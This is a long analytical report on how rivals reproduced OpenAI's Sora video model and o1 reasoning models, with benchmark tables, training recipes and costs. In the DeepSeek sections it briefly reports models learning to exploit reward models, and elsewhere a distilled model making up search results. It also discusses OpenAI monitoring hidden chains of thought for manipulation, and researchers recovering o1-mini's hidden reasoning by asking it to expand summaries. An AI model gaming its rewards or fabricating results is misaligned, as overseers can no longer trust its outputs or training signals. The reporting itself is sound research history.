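1. A compression network reduces an image of 256 × 256 pixels, or 196,608 numbers, to a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers in each cell, or 4,096 numbers.
2. The program cuts the grid into squares of 2 × 2 cells, which gives 256 patches.
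3. The transformer treats each patch as a token and predicts the noise in all of them together.
4. After the last step of noise removal, a decoder turns the grid back into pixels.

For video, the compression and the patches cover time as well as height and width. Peebles and Xie also found that images got steadily better as they used more compute per image, whether they enlarged the network or cut the grid into smaller patches. This was an early sign that developers could get better results by scaling up the approach.

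### A design that two groups published in 2022

Peebles did this work as a Berkeley student interning at Meta, and later helped develop Sora at OpenAI. Their paper came out in December 2022, fourteen months before anyone outside OpenAI saw Sora.

Three months earlier, a group at Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions had published a very similar design, U-ViT, in *All are Worth Words* (Bao, Nie and colleagues, 2022). Like Peebles and Xie's model, U-ViT cut images into patches and replaced the usual convolutional network with a transformer, though it kept that network's long shortcuts between early and late layers. The two designs are a clear case of parallel development, and they performed almost equally well. On a standard test of image quality, where lower is better, U-ViT scored 2.29 and Peebles and Xie's model scored 2.27.

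The design had also been applied to video before. In January 2024, a month before Sora, the paper *Latte* described a diffusion transformer for video. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)*, a commentary on OpenAI's clips, called Sora an early example of the combination and mentioned another recent one. OpenAI's contribution was to scale the design up and show that this worked.

### Who followed, and how well

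| Follower | Developer | Date | Time since OpenAI showed Sora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Sora and Open-Sora-Plan | Open projects | March 2024 | 1 month |
| Vidu | Shengshu and Tsinghua | May 2024 (paper) | 3 months |
| Kling | Kuaishou | June 2024 | 4 months |
| Qingying | Zhipu | By July 2024 | 5 months at most |
| Hailuo, Wanxiang | MiniMax, Alibaba | By September 2024 | 7 months at most |
| Gen-3 and Luma's model | Runway, Luma | By October 2024 | 8 months at most |
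| Movie Gen | Meta | 4 October 2024 (paper) | 232 days |
| HunyuanVideo | Tencent | December 2024 | 10 months |

The launch date for Kling comes from vc.ru's *FT*, a Russian summary of a Financial Times article. The dates for Qingying, Hailuo and Wanxiang come from the references in *EchoTorrent* (2026). Launch dates don't measure quality, and there is less evidence on that.

Meta has the best claim to have matched Sora before Sora was released. *Movie Gen* (2024) reports better overall video quality than Sora, Gen-3 and Luma's model. Meta's researchers couldn't run Sora, so they must have compared their videos with clips that OpenAI had published, presumably some of its best, which should have favoured Sora. But Meta made the comparison itself, and its clips lasted at most 16 seconds, while OpenAI had shown clips of up to a minute. Meta had also only demonstrated its model, and Tencent's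 researchers pointed out two months later that it had set no date for an open release.

Tencent did release its model. According to *HunyuanVideo* (2024), 60 people rated videos made from more than 1,500 prompts and were more satisfied with Tencent's than with those from Gen-3, Luma's version 1.6 or three commercial Chinese models. The developer again ran the test itself, and didn't include Sora.

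The open projects were quick but weaker. *Open-Sora* (2024) says its developers reproduced key techniques from OpenAI's report and could make clips of up to 16 seconds. This was some way short of replicating Sora, since nobody outside OpenAI knew the rest of the method. According to *The Dawn of Video Generation* (2024), Zhipu had reported by August 2024 that CogVideoX, the open version of Qingying, performed much better than the June version of Open-Sora.

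Rivals arguably still haven't matched the length of the video in Sora's demonstration. Sutter (2026), in *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026*, gives 15 to 30 seconds as the usual clip length in November 2026. The computation needed for longer videos may explain this better than a lack of ability. A transformer with full attention compares every patch with every other, so a video 3.75 times as long (a minute instead of 16 seconds) needs about 14 times as many comparisons.

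### What the followers had to work out

Filtering the video was a large part of the work. Tencent's researchers split their raw footage into single shots, removed near-duplicates, and trained or borrowed programs to find blur, watermarks, subtitles and shots with little motion. They tightened these filters as training moved from small, short clips to larger ones. For the last stage, people picked about a million clips by hand, using criteria such as lighting, colour and whether an action was complete. Meta trained on roughly 100 million videos and a billion images, and also finished with a small, carefully chosen set.

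OpenAI had revealed that detailed captions helped, but a rival still had to build the captioning model. Tencent's model described each clip under seven headings, including background, style, lighting and type of shot. A second program recognised 14 camera movements, such as zooming in or panning left, so that users could request them.

Followers also had to build their own compression networks, which a video model needs. Meta's shrank video eightfold in each of time, height and width. A 16-second clip at 16 frames a second has 256 frames, and at 768 × 768 pixels it becomes a grid of 32 × 96 × 96. Cutting each frame of the grid into 2 × 2 patches leaves 32 × 48 × 48 = 73,728 tokens, 288 times as many as in Peebles and Xie's image. Without the compression in time, there would be eight times as many tokens and 64 times as many comparisons between them.

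Getting this compression right took trial and error. Meta's researchers found bright spots in their decoded videos, traced them to extreme values in the compressed grid, and added a penalty for such values during training. Tencent compressed video only fourfold in time and trained its network from scratch, whereas Meta had adapted one made for images. On a standard measure of how closely decoded video matches the original, Tencent's network scored 35.4 decibels and Open-Sora's scored 30.2. Open-Sora's network stored a quarter as many numbers per grid cell as Tencent's, which probably hurt its picture quality.

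Meta and Tencent both trained with flow matching instead of the method OpenAI had described. In flow matching, each training example is a linear mixture, t × video + (1 − t) × noise, with t between 0 and 1, and the network predicts the difference between the video and the noise. Meta's researchers found that this worked better than ordinary diffusion. OpenAI's report helped rivals start, but they didn't need to copy it closely.

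Followers knew that more compute improved quality, but they still had to work out how to use it. Tencent's researchers found that simply enlarging the data, network and compute together was inefficient. By testing how much each should grow relative to the others, they cut the compute needed for a given quality to as little as a fifth. They settled on a model with 13 billion parameters, compared with 30 billion in Meta's largest video model.

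### How much was already under way

The Tsinghua group would probably have built a video generator without OpenAI's demonstration. Fan Bao is the first author and Jun Zhu the last on both *Vidu* (2024) and the U-ViT paper. *Vidu* cites U-ViT and a 2023 project by the same group that trained one transformer on several kinds of data at scale. It also cites OpenAI's report, so Sora may have sped up the work or changed its goals, but three months is very little time to start from nothing.

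Open-Sora, which appeared the month after Sora and took its name from it, is closer to a direct response. Sora seems to have prompted both open projects, but they began with Latte's code, which was older than OpenAI's demonstration. *Sora* (2024), a review that outsiders wrote within weeks of the demonstration, predicted that the model would push researchers towards combining diffusion with transformers.

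Meta is an unusual case because one of its interns had helped invent the design in 2022, but OpenAI was the first to show what it could do with video at scale. Google had been in a similar position before GPT-3.

Kuaishou is the hardest to judge because no dated record shows what it was doing in early 2024. Four months would be very fast for all the filtering, captioning, compression and training that Tencent describes, so Kuaishou probably already had some of this in place. It also ran a large short-video service, an obvious source of training data that most American developers lacked.

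This suggests that the demonstration saved most rivals months rather than years, because the design was public and researchers had already applied it to video. OpenAI's clips mainly gave companies a reason to pay for a large version. The companies that moved fastest had relevant research or video of their own.

### Who leads in late 2026, and what became of Sora

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, with sound and an app for sharing clips. In *Sora 2 is here* (2025), the company said the original Sora was in many ways "the GPT‑1 moment for video", a modest comparison, since GPT-1 came two generations before GPT-3. In January 2026 Sora 2 was level with Google's best model on Arena (2026), a site where people compare two videos without knowing which model made each. The table gives the score of each company's best model.

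| Company | 27 January 2026 | 12 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 1261 | 1457 |
| Alibaba | 1266 | 1435 |
| Google | 1370 | 1372 |
| OpenAI | 1370 | 1368 |

On the usual scale for such ratings, a model d points ahead should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of its comparisons. By this formula, ByteDance's best model would have beaten OpenAI's about 35% of the time in January and 63% in May. According to vc.ru's summary, the Financial Times attributed the Chinese lead partly to the short videos on TikTok, its Chinese version Douyin, and Kuaishou.

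Google was back in front by 5 November, when its Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash took first place on both of Arena's video rankings, according to DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*. The order depends on the test, though. 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026) describes a Chinese ranking from October for turning still images into video, in which MiniMax came first with 71.5 points, ahead of an earlier Gemini Omni with 67.4 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 with 64.6. The evaluators gave zero for requests that a model refused, which lowered the scores of the Google and ByteDance models.

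OpenAI had left the field by then. It announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing Sora, and shut it down on 26 April. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney's $1B Investment* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, says the company wanted to focus on business customers and coding before going public. Business Standard adds that OpenAI cited the high cost of running the service. Poor quality was probably not the reason, since OpenAI's model was still close to Google's on Arena in May.

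Sora may return through a start-up that makes video tools for filmmakers, co-founded by Bill Peebles. In October 2026 OpenAI was discussing giving the start-up access to the model, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026), which relays a report based on a single source.

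## OpenAI's o1: what it revealed and who matched it when

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, two language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. The same day it published test scores for the full o1, which it was still developing. Unlike Sora's rivals, who had only selected clips to study, o1's rivals could put their own questions to the preview straight away. But they couldn't see its working, and OpenAI said very little about how it had trained the model.

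Sixty-nine days after OpenAI released o1-preview, DeepSeek announced that it had matched it. By 130 days after that release, DeepSeek had a model that equalled the full o1 in mathematics but was still behind in science.

### What OpenAI published

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported the largest gains in mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems on the first attempt, o1-preview 44.6% and the full o1 74.4%. The full o1's score rose to 83.3% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers to each problem, and to 93% when it used a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000. A rival could therefore appear closer to o1 than it was by comparing its own score from many attempts per problem with o1's first-attempt score.

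Independent testing also found a large improvement. Epoch AI's *o1-preview* reports that the model scored 31% on a set of mock AIME exams, compared with 6% for GPT-4o.

Two charts were probably more useful to rivals than the scores. One showed o1's accuracy on AIME rising as OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning, and the other showed it rising as the model spent longer on each answer. Both plotted compute on a logarithmic scale, so each equal step along the axis multiplied the compute by the same amount. They showed rivals that the method kept improving with scale, which is a good reason to pay for a large attempt.

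OpenAI also named the general method, saying that a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" had taught o1 to use its chain of thought productively. It said that through this training o1 learned to notice mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change approach when stuck. It published chains of thought for eight problems as examples, including a cipher and a crossword.

In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison described o1 as a specialised extension of a trick people had been using for about two years, telling a model to "think step by step". OpenAI's contribution was to show how much training could improve a model's step-by-step reasoning.

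### What OpenAI hid

OpenAI didn't describe its learning algorithm, the problems it trained on or how it rewarded answers, and it didn't say how much compute it used. Outside the eight samples, users saw only a model-written summary of each chain of thought.

OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding the chain of thought. It hoped to monitor the text for problems such as a model planning to manipulate the user. That works only if the model can write freely, so OpenAI did not want to train it to keep its chain of thought polite or within the rules. But without such training, the text might contain things OpenAI did not want users to read. The company also cited user experience and "competitive advantage". The safety argument is reasonable, but it is hard to say whether it mattered more than the commercial one.

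Hiding the text made distillation harder because rivals could collect o1's answers but not the reasoning behind them, which they most needed to imitate. The eight samples come to about 41,000 tokens, nearly half of them from a single mathematics problem. That was enough to study but far too little to train on.

### Guessing at the method

Many outsiders expected o1 to depend on tree search, in which a program explores several possible next steps, then several continuations of each, and abandons the branches that look bad. DeepMind's AlphaGo had combined tree search with reinforcement learning to beat the best human Go players. The investment firm Sequoia Capital's interview with three of o1's developers, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*, introduces the model as a merger of language models with "AlphaGo-style" learning. In December 2024, *Scaling of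 Search and Learning* still proposed search as one of the main parts of a plan to reproduce o1.

A search needs a way to tell good steps from bad. The usual proposal was a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. OpenAI's post may have encouraged this guess by mentioning a learned scoring function twice, once for AIME and once for a programming contest. In both cases OpenAI used the function to choose among finished answers, and the post did not say that OpenAI had used one in training.

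A group led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University tried to build what outsiders were describing, and published its progress after less than four weeks. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *O1 Replication Journey*, began with OpenAI's eight samples. They found that harder problems had longer chains of thought, from 510 tokens for a question about safety to 18,751 for the mathematics problem. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" often marked the places where the model reconsidered. The group concluded that it needed training examples containing mistakes and corrections, and made them as follows:

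1. A language model with seven billion parameters proposes several first steps for a mathematics problem, then several next steps for each of those. With three options at each of ten steps, the last round alone would have 3^10 = 59,049 steps.
2. To keep this affordable, a reward model judges every step and the program keeps only a few that seem correct.
3. The program follows a path to the right answer but takes some wrong turns on the way, and records why each was wrong.
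4. GPT-4o rewrites the record as continuous reasoning.

The group found that o1-mini was the best judge for the second step. On one set of solutions it scored 0.855 on a measure where 1 is perfect, while the best openly available reward model scored 0.735. So the group was already using OpenAI's product to help reproduce it, while still looking for the method behind it.

Qin and colleagues trained two versions of their small model on 327 of these examples and, for comparison, trained separate copies on the same solutions without the wrong turns. On 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, the first version scored 47.0% when trained with the wrong turns and 38.6% without them, and the second scored 42.8% and 34.8%. One of the trained models also showed the behaviour they wanted on an algebra problem, where it made an arithmetic slip, found that its result failed a later check,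 went back and got the right answer.

The group called this the most crucial component of o1 that it had "successfully decoded", which goes well beyond the evidence. Including mistakes in the training data helped a model much weaker than o1-preview, which scored 85.5% on MATH, but the experiment didn't show that OpenAI had made its training data this way. In the same paper, the researchers say their explanation of o1's long reasoning is a hypothesis they can't yet verify.

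DeepSeek later got good results from a simpler method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company rewarded reasoning mainly for correct final answers, and avoided reward models for this part of the training because the model could learn to exploit them. OpenAI may have done something different, but a rival evidently didn't need to have every step judged.

### The shortcut through o1's own answers

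The Shanghai group's second paper, *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (November 2024), used a much easier method. OpenAI had hidden the original chain of thought, but a customer could recover enough of it to be useful by asking o1-mini to expand its summaries into fuller reasoning. The researchers did this, then trained a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen team on the results. It solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini.

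A margin of one problem is weak evidence for the words "Surpassing O1-preview" in the paper's subtitle. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) ran another reasoning model on the same exam 25 times, and its score ranged from 17 problems (56.7%) to 24 (80.0%). *Scaling of Search and Learning* also points out that the student had not beaten its teacher, which was o1-mini rather than o1-preview.

Training on mathematics alone had mixed effects on other tasks. Three experts' ratings of the model's answers to general questions rose from 81.6 to 88 out of 100 on one set and from 77.2 to 87.2 on another. Its accuracy fell on three tests of factual knowledge, at worst from 69.1% to 62.7%. One cause was that the model had begun to write as if it were using a search engine, with made-up results.

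The researchers then criticised the method they had just used. They suspected that other teams were quietly distilling o1 and presenting the result as their own advance. They argued that this would leave the field with good scores but little understanding of how to make the next breakthrough. To encourage openness, they graded seven replication attempts on how much the teams had disclosed about their data, methods, tests and software.

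| Attempt | Disclosure score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| O1 Replication Journey, second paper | 79 |
| O1 Replication Journey, first paper | 76 |
| Open O1 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | 20 |
| k0-math, from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI | 16 |
| LLaMA-O1 | 11 |
| Skywork O1 | 0 |

The group designed the scale, gave itself the top two places and described its own score of 79 as perfect. More importantly, a low score is not evidence of distillation, because a company can keep a method private for many reasons. DeepSeek had published almost nothing about its preview when the group graded it, but it described R1's training in detail two months later.

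The paper also claims that a model trained by distillation can never really surpass its teacher. This may be true of distillation alone, but developers can continue with reinforcement learning. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a small model DeepSeek had distilled from R1 scored 55.5% on AIME. Skywork, another developer, trained it further and reached 69.8%. This was still below R1's 79.8%, but it closed more than half of the gap.

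### Who followed, and how well

In the table below, the AIME, MATH and GPQA Diamond columns give percentages. GPQA Diamond consists of very hard science questions, and the Codeforces column gives a rating for competitive programming.

| Model | Shown | Days after o1-preview | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 0 | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 | 1258 |
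| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 0 | 63.6 | – | – | – |
| Full o1, scores only | 12 September 2024 | 0 | 74.4 | 94.8 | 77.3 | 1673 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 | 52.5 | 91.6 | Below o1-preview | 1450 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 27 November 2024 | 76 | – | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 2029 |

DeepSeek (2024) claimed only "o1-preview-level performance" on AIME and MATH for its first model, R1-Lite-Preview, and the scores support that. The company also published a chart showing that accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning. *Reasoning Revealed* reports that the model's AIME score rose from 21% with fewer than 1,000 tokens to 66.7% with more than 100,000. DeepSeek had thus reproduced both o1-preview's scores and the effect shown in one of OpenAI's two charts. It also let users read the whole chain of thought.

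R1-Lite-Preview was weaker outside mathematics, trailing o1-preview on GPQA Diamond, the coding test LiveCodeBench and a set of logic puzzles. The size of its lead on Codeforces is uncertain because DeepSeek's comparison rated o1-preview at 1,428, while OpenAI had reported 1,258. On the usual scale for such ratings, R1-Lite-Preview would be expected to win 53% of contests against o1-preview at the first rating and 75% at the second.

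A week later Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ-32B-Preview, which anyone could download. Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, called it "clearly inspired by" o1. Qwen's *QwQ-32B-Preview* describes the model as experimental and warns that it may switch languages unexpectedly or reason in circles without reaching an answer. The release was more a demonstration that Qwen could use the approach than a finished rival. According to *Compact Reasoning*, the team's later QwQ-32B scored 79.5% on AIME, almost the same as the much larger R1.

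Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking), Moonshot (Kimi k1.5), xAI (Grok 3) and Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) had all released reasoning models by the end of February 2025. So many releases in under six months suggest that the approach was within reach of most companies with a strong base model, but they don't show how many of these companies had started before September 2024.

### Was DeepSeek chasing an old model?

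One objection to the 69-day figure is that OpenAI had called its release a preview and shown much better scores for the full o1 on the same day. *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, a post written when R1-Lite-Preview came out, noted that the full model was much stronger. By then, OpenAI had also had two more months to improve the full model.

The objection is right about R1-Lite-Preview. OpenAI's demonstration included the full o1's scores, so a follower had to reach those to match everything OpenAI had shown. DeepSeek's model also trailed o1-mini, which was available at the September launch and solved 63.6% of the AIME problems, 11 points more than R1-Lite-Preview did in DeepSeek's main result.

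It is less persuasive against R1, which beat the full o1's September scores in mathematics and programming. *DeepSeek-R1* also compares R1 with a version of o1 from 17 December. R1 scored slightly higher on AIME (79.8% to 79.2%) and MATH (97.3% to 96.4%), and slightly lower on Codeforces (2,029 to 2,061). These differences are small enough to call the two models level in mathematics and programming.

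The exception is science, where R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, below both the December o1's 75.7% and the 73.3% that OpenAI had reported for o1-preview. People who say R1 matched o1 in four months are usually thinking of mathematics and code. Those subjects suit DeepSeek's kind of training because correct answers are easy to check automatically.

OpenAI had already announced o1's successor, o3, in December, and it released o3 with a small model, o4-mini, in April 2025. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* reports that o4-mini scored 93.4% on AIME, nearly 14 points above R1. If R1 was that far behind the small model, it had almost certainly not matched o3.

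| What DeepSeek had to match | When it did | Delay from 12 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview in mathematics | 20 November 2024 | 69 days |
| o1-mini on AIME | 20 January 2025 | 130 days |
| Full o1 in mathematics and programming | 20 January 2025 | 130 days |
| o1-preview on GPQA Diamond | Not with R1 | More than 130 days |
| o3 in mathematics | Not by April 2025 | More than 6 months |

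The 130-day figure is the fairest single measure of how quickly a rival reproduced what OpenAI had shown. The o3 row instead shows that DeepSeek had not caught up with OpenAI.

The delay is much longer if it is measured from the start of OpenAI's own work. Press reports in late 2023 described an OpenAI research project called Q*, which many people took to be the beginning of o1. If OpenAI had the central idea by the summer of 2023, R1 came about a year and a half later. But OpenAI itself needed more than a year to get from that idea to o1-preview, so a year and a half is a better estimate of its original head start than of how long rivals took to copy what it had demonstrated.

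The 69 days may overstate how quickly DeepSeek reacted. If a full training run takes three months, as Epoch AI assumes, one begun on the day of OpenAI's announcement would not have finished by then. DeepSeek could have saved time by adding reinforcement learning to a base model it already had, or it could have been working on reasoning before September. It did repeat the work quickly, though. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* notes that R1-Lite-Preview had fewer parameters than R1 and a different base model, so DeepSeek had reasoning working on two separate models within 61 days.

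## What DeepSeek and Moonshot still had to work out

OpenAI had named reinforcement learning as the method behind o1, but rivals still had to work out how to reward the reasoning, how strong a base model they needed, and whether the method used tree search. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI published their answers in January 2025. The two methods were similar, and simpler than many outsiders had expected.

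DeepSeek gave the fuller account. It described R1 in a paper that month and later revised the paper. In September 2025 Nature published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, with a long supplement on data, costs and failed attempts.

### R1-Zero: training on right and wrong answers

DeepSeek started with an experimental model, R1-Zero, to see how far reinforcement learning could go on its own. The base model was DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek had trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual rule of thumb for training compute, applied to the parameters in use, gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

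Developers normally train a base model to imitate good answers before they begin reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. DeepSeek skipped this because it suspected that human examples would keep the model from finding better ways to reason. Each step of training went as follows:

1. DeepSeek took 32 problems with answers that a program could check, such as a mathematics question with a numerical result or a programming task with tests.
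2. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, giving its reasoning first and then its final answer.
3. The program gave an answer 1 point if the result was right and nothing if it was wrong. A second reward encouraged the model to keep its reasoning and its final answer in their proper places.
4. DeepSeek adjusted the model to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

No part of the reward judged the reasoning itself. For the last step DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others to the same problem:

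advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. Leaving aside the reward for format, the mean reward is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, so a rare success counts for more. If all eight were correct, or all eight wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

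Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. Two restraints keep the model from changing too abruptly. One is a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest model every 400 steps. The other is a cap on how much credit an answer can earn by becoming more likely. For R1 itself, DeepSeek set this cap very loosely, at 11 times the answer's original probability. It had found that a tight cap kept the model from learning from many tokens, but that too loose a cap could make training unstable.

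The standard alternative to GRPO, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict from a partial answer how good the finished one will be. This is hard with long reasoning because the model may later correct a mistake. In DeepSeek's test on a model with 16 billion parameters, PPO with a common default setting did considerably worse than GRPO, but after some tuning it did nearly as well. GRPO saved DeepSeek memory and experiments, but a rival that knew only PPO could probably have succeeded with it.

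The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. The model wrote 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million in total. The January 2025 version of the paper gives a final score of 71.0%. Only the revised score beats the 74.4% that OpenAI had reported for the full o1 in September 2024. Both versions report 86.7% when R1-Zero answers each problem several times and its most common answer is counted.

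The model also learned to write at greater length and to check its work, though DeepSeek had not taught it to do either. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent during training, and "wait" became common only after about step 8,000. The base model had already been trained on a lot of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, and DeepSeek says this let it produce plausible attempts that reinforcement learning could then select from.

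### Making the answers readable

R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of its reasoning, and it was weak at ordinary tasks such as writing. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 from the same base model in four stages:

1. It collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct answers. People rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same manner, and people checked the results. The base model then trained on these examples.
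2. It repeated the reinforcement learning with an extra reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language.
3. It had the resulting model write about 600,000 correct solutions, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and trained the base model again on the whole set.
4. It ran a second, shorter round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

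DeepSeek had to use reward models to score helpfulness and harmlessness, since no program can check whether a reply is helpful. It used them only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps because the model being trained learned to exploit them. In one experiment, the helpfulness score kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests.

These stages improved more than the style. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on LiveCodeBench, a coding test.

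| Version | Medium problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 58.8 | 17.1 |
| R1 after the first stage | 73.3 | 23.2 |
| After the second | 81.8 | 30.4 |
| After the third | 81.4 | 33.2 |
| Finished R1 | 83.5 | 34.4 |

R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, little different from R1-Zero. But on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, R1 scored only 71.5%, while R1-Zero had scored 75.8%, level with the December version of o1. R1's failure to match o1 in science therefore seems to have come from the work done to make the model presentable.

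The first stage also made R1 more likely to write "I" when reasoning, whereas R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns. DeepSeek chose this style because users liked it, but warns that it may lead them to trust the model too much.

### What DeepSeek tried without success

DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves instead of using the extra length to reason. DeepSeek saw large gains only after moving to models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters. A rival that could afford to test only small models might easily have concluded that the method didn't work.

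DeepSeek also tried process reward models, which score each step of a solution, but found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and harder to tell whether a given step was right. Labels from other models were unreliable, and human labels were too slow to collect in bulk. The model being trained also learned to earn high scores without reasoning better, so DeepSeek would have had to keep retraining the reward model. DeepSeek says in the supplement that process reward models are good at picking the best of several finished answers, which is how OpenAI had used its learned scoring function for o1.

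The third failure was Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaGo. DeepSeek split answers into parts, used a program to explore different continuations, and trained a second network to score how promising each one was. A language model can continue a text in vastly more ways than a chess player can move, so DeepSeek limited the branches to keep the search manageable. The model then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The scoring network was also hard to train well enough to guide further improvement. The search could help a finished model answer questions, but DeepSeek couldn't keep improving the model by training it on its own searches.

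DeepSeek spent time on both of the methods that outsiders had guessed were behind o1 before settling on a simpler one. It cautions that other developers might still make those methods work.

### Checking the answers

Rewarding correct answers is simple only if the checking is reliable. DeepSeek gathered 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 8,000 software bugs, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. It left out mathematical proofs because a program can't easily tell whether a proof is right.

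Programming contests publish their problems but often keep their test cases private, so DeepSeek had to create its own. It had an older model write programs that generated test cases for 7,655 problems. It discarded any test that known correct solutions failed, then kept only the remaining tests that caught known wrong solutions.

Moonshot also had difficulty checking answers automatically. *Kimi k1.5* (2025) reports that from a sample of 1,000 programming contest problems, Moonshot's automatic method produced usable tests for only 323. Mathematics answers were hard to check because the same answer can take several forms, such as a² − 4 and (a + 2)(a − 2). Moonshot trained one model to judge directly whether an answer matched the reference and another to reason about it first. In spot checks, the first was right about 84% of the time and the second 98.5%, so the second made roughly a tenth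 as many errors.

A model can also get the right answer by luck and earn a reward for bad reasoning. Moonshot dropped multiple-choice and true-or-false questions for this reason. It also had a model guess the answer to each remaining general question without reasoning, and removed the question if any of eight guesses was right. DeepSeek kept its multiple-choice questions, each with four to eight options, and still got a strong model, so Moonshot's precaution may have been unnecessary when the mixture of problems is large enough.

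### What Moonshot did differently

Moonshot presented k1.5 as a match for o1. The model scored 77.5% on AIME and 96.2% on MATH, slightly above the scores OpenAI had published in September, but trailed o1 on LiveCodeBench, 62.5% to 67.2%. DeepSeek and Moonshot published in the same month, so neither is likely to have copied the other's finished method.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi k1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples before reinforcement learning | None for R1-Zero, thousands before R1's first round | About two million examples of many kinds, then a small set of long solutions |
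| What each answer's reward is compared with | The group's mean, scaled by the standard deviation | The group's mean |
| Context or answer length in training | Answers up to 65,536 tokens for R1-Zero, 32,768 in R1's first round | Context up to about 128,000 tokens |
| Tree search and step-by-step rewards | Tried and dropped | Not used |
| Input | Text | Text and images |

Moonshot's researchers arrived at their method by thinking about tree search. Everything such a search explores and records can be written as text, so a model with a long enough context could in principle do the search itself, trying an idea and backtracking when it fails. The researchers found that accuracy rose as answers grew longer, and they treat context length as a separate dimension to scale.

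Moonshot also left out the second network that PPO uses to judge partial answers, and gave a reason beyond saving memory. That network would penalize a wrong step immediately. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model that takes a wrong step and recovers still gets the full reward, so it practices correcting itself. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it fits the self-correction that DeepSeek saw in R1-Zero.

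Moonshot's method also learned from wrong answers, and it needed considerably fewer examples to reach the same accuracy as a method that trains only on a model's best answers. Moonshot chose problems according to how often the model failed them. A problem the model solved 20% of the time was four times as likely to come up as one it solved 80% of the time, so less compute was wasted on problems the model had already mastered.

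Some answers run to tens of thousands of tokens while others finish quickly, so if every chip has to wait for the longest answer, most of them stand idle. Moonshot stopped any answer that reached a fixed length, saved it and continued it in the next round, a technique it calls partial rollouts. DeepSeek instead generated answers faster, partly by having the model predict several tokens at a time, and ran the slow checking programs while other work continued.

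Both companies also had to switch the same chips between generating answers and training on them. Moonshot cut the switch from training to generating to less than a minute, and the switch back to about ten seconds. OpenAI had disclosed nothing about this, and a follower without good engineers could have lost months on it even with the right algorithm.

### What R1 cost, and how long it took

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 198 hours, and R1 on the same chips for about 80 hours. Preparing training examples brought the total to 147,000 chip-hours, which comes to $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

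That figure leaves out the base model, which cost about $6 million according to Scientific American, roughly 20 times as much. It also leaves out salaries, earlier research and experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older chips. A laboratory that knew the method and already had a comparable base model could have repeated the training done on top of it for a few hundred thousand dollars, but most had no such model.

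Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took just over eight days on an existing base model, which helps explain how DeepSeek could announce its first reasoning model 69 days after o1-preview. DeepSeek could have started after OpenAI's announcement and still had time for several attempts, especially since its first reasoning model was smaller than R1-Zero. The 69-day gap is therefore only weak evidence that DeepSeek had begun before September.

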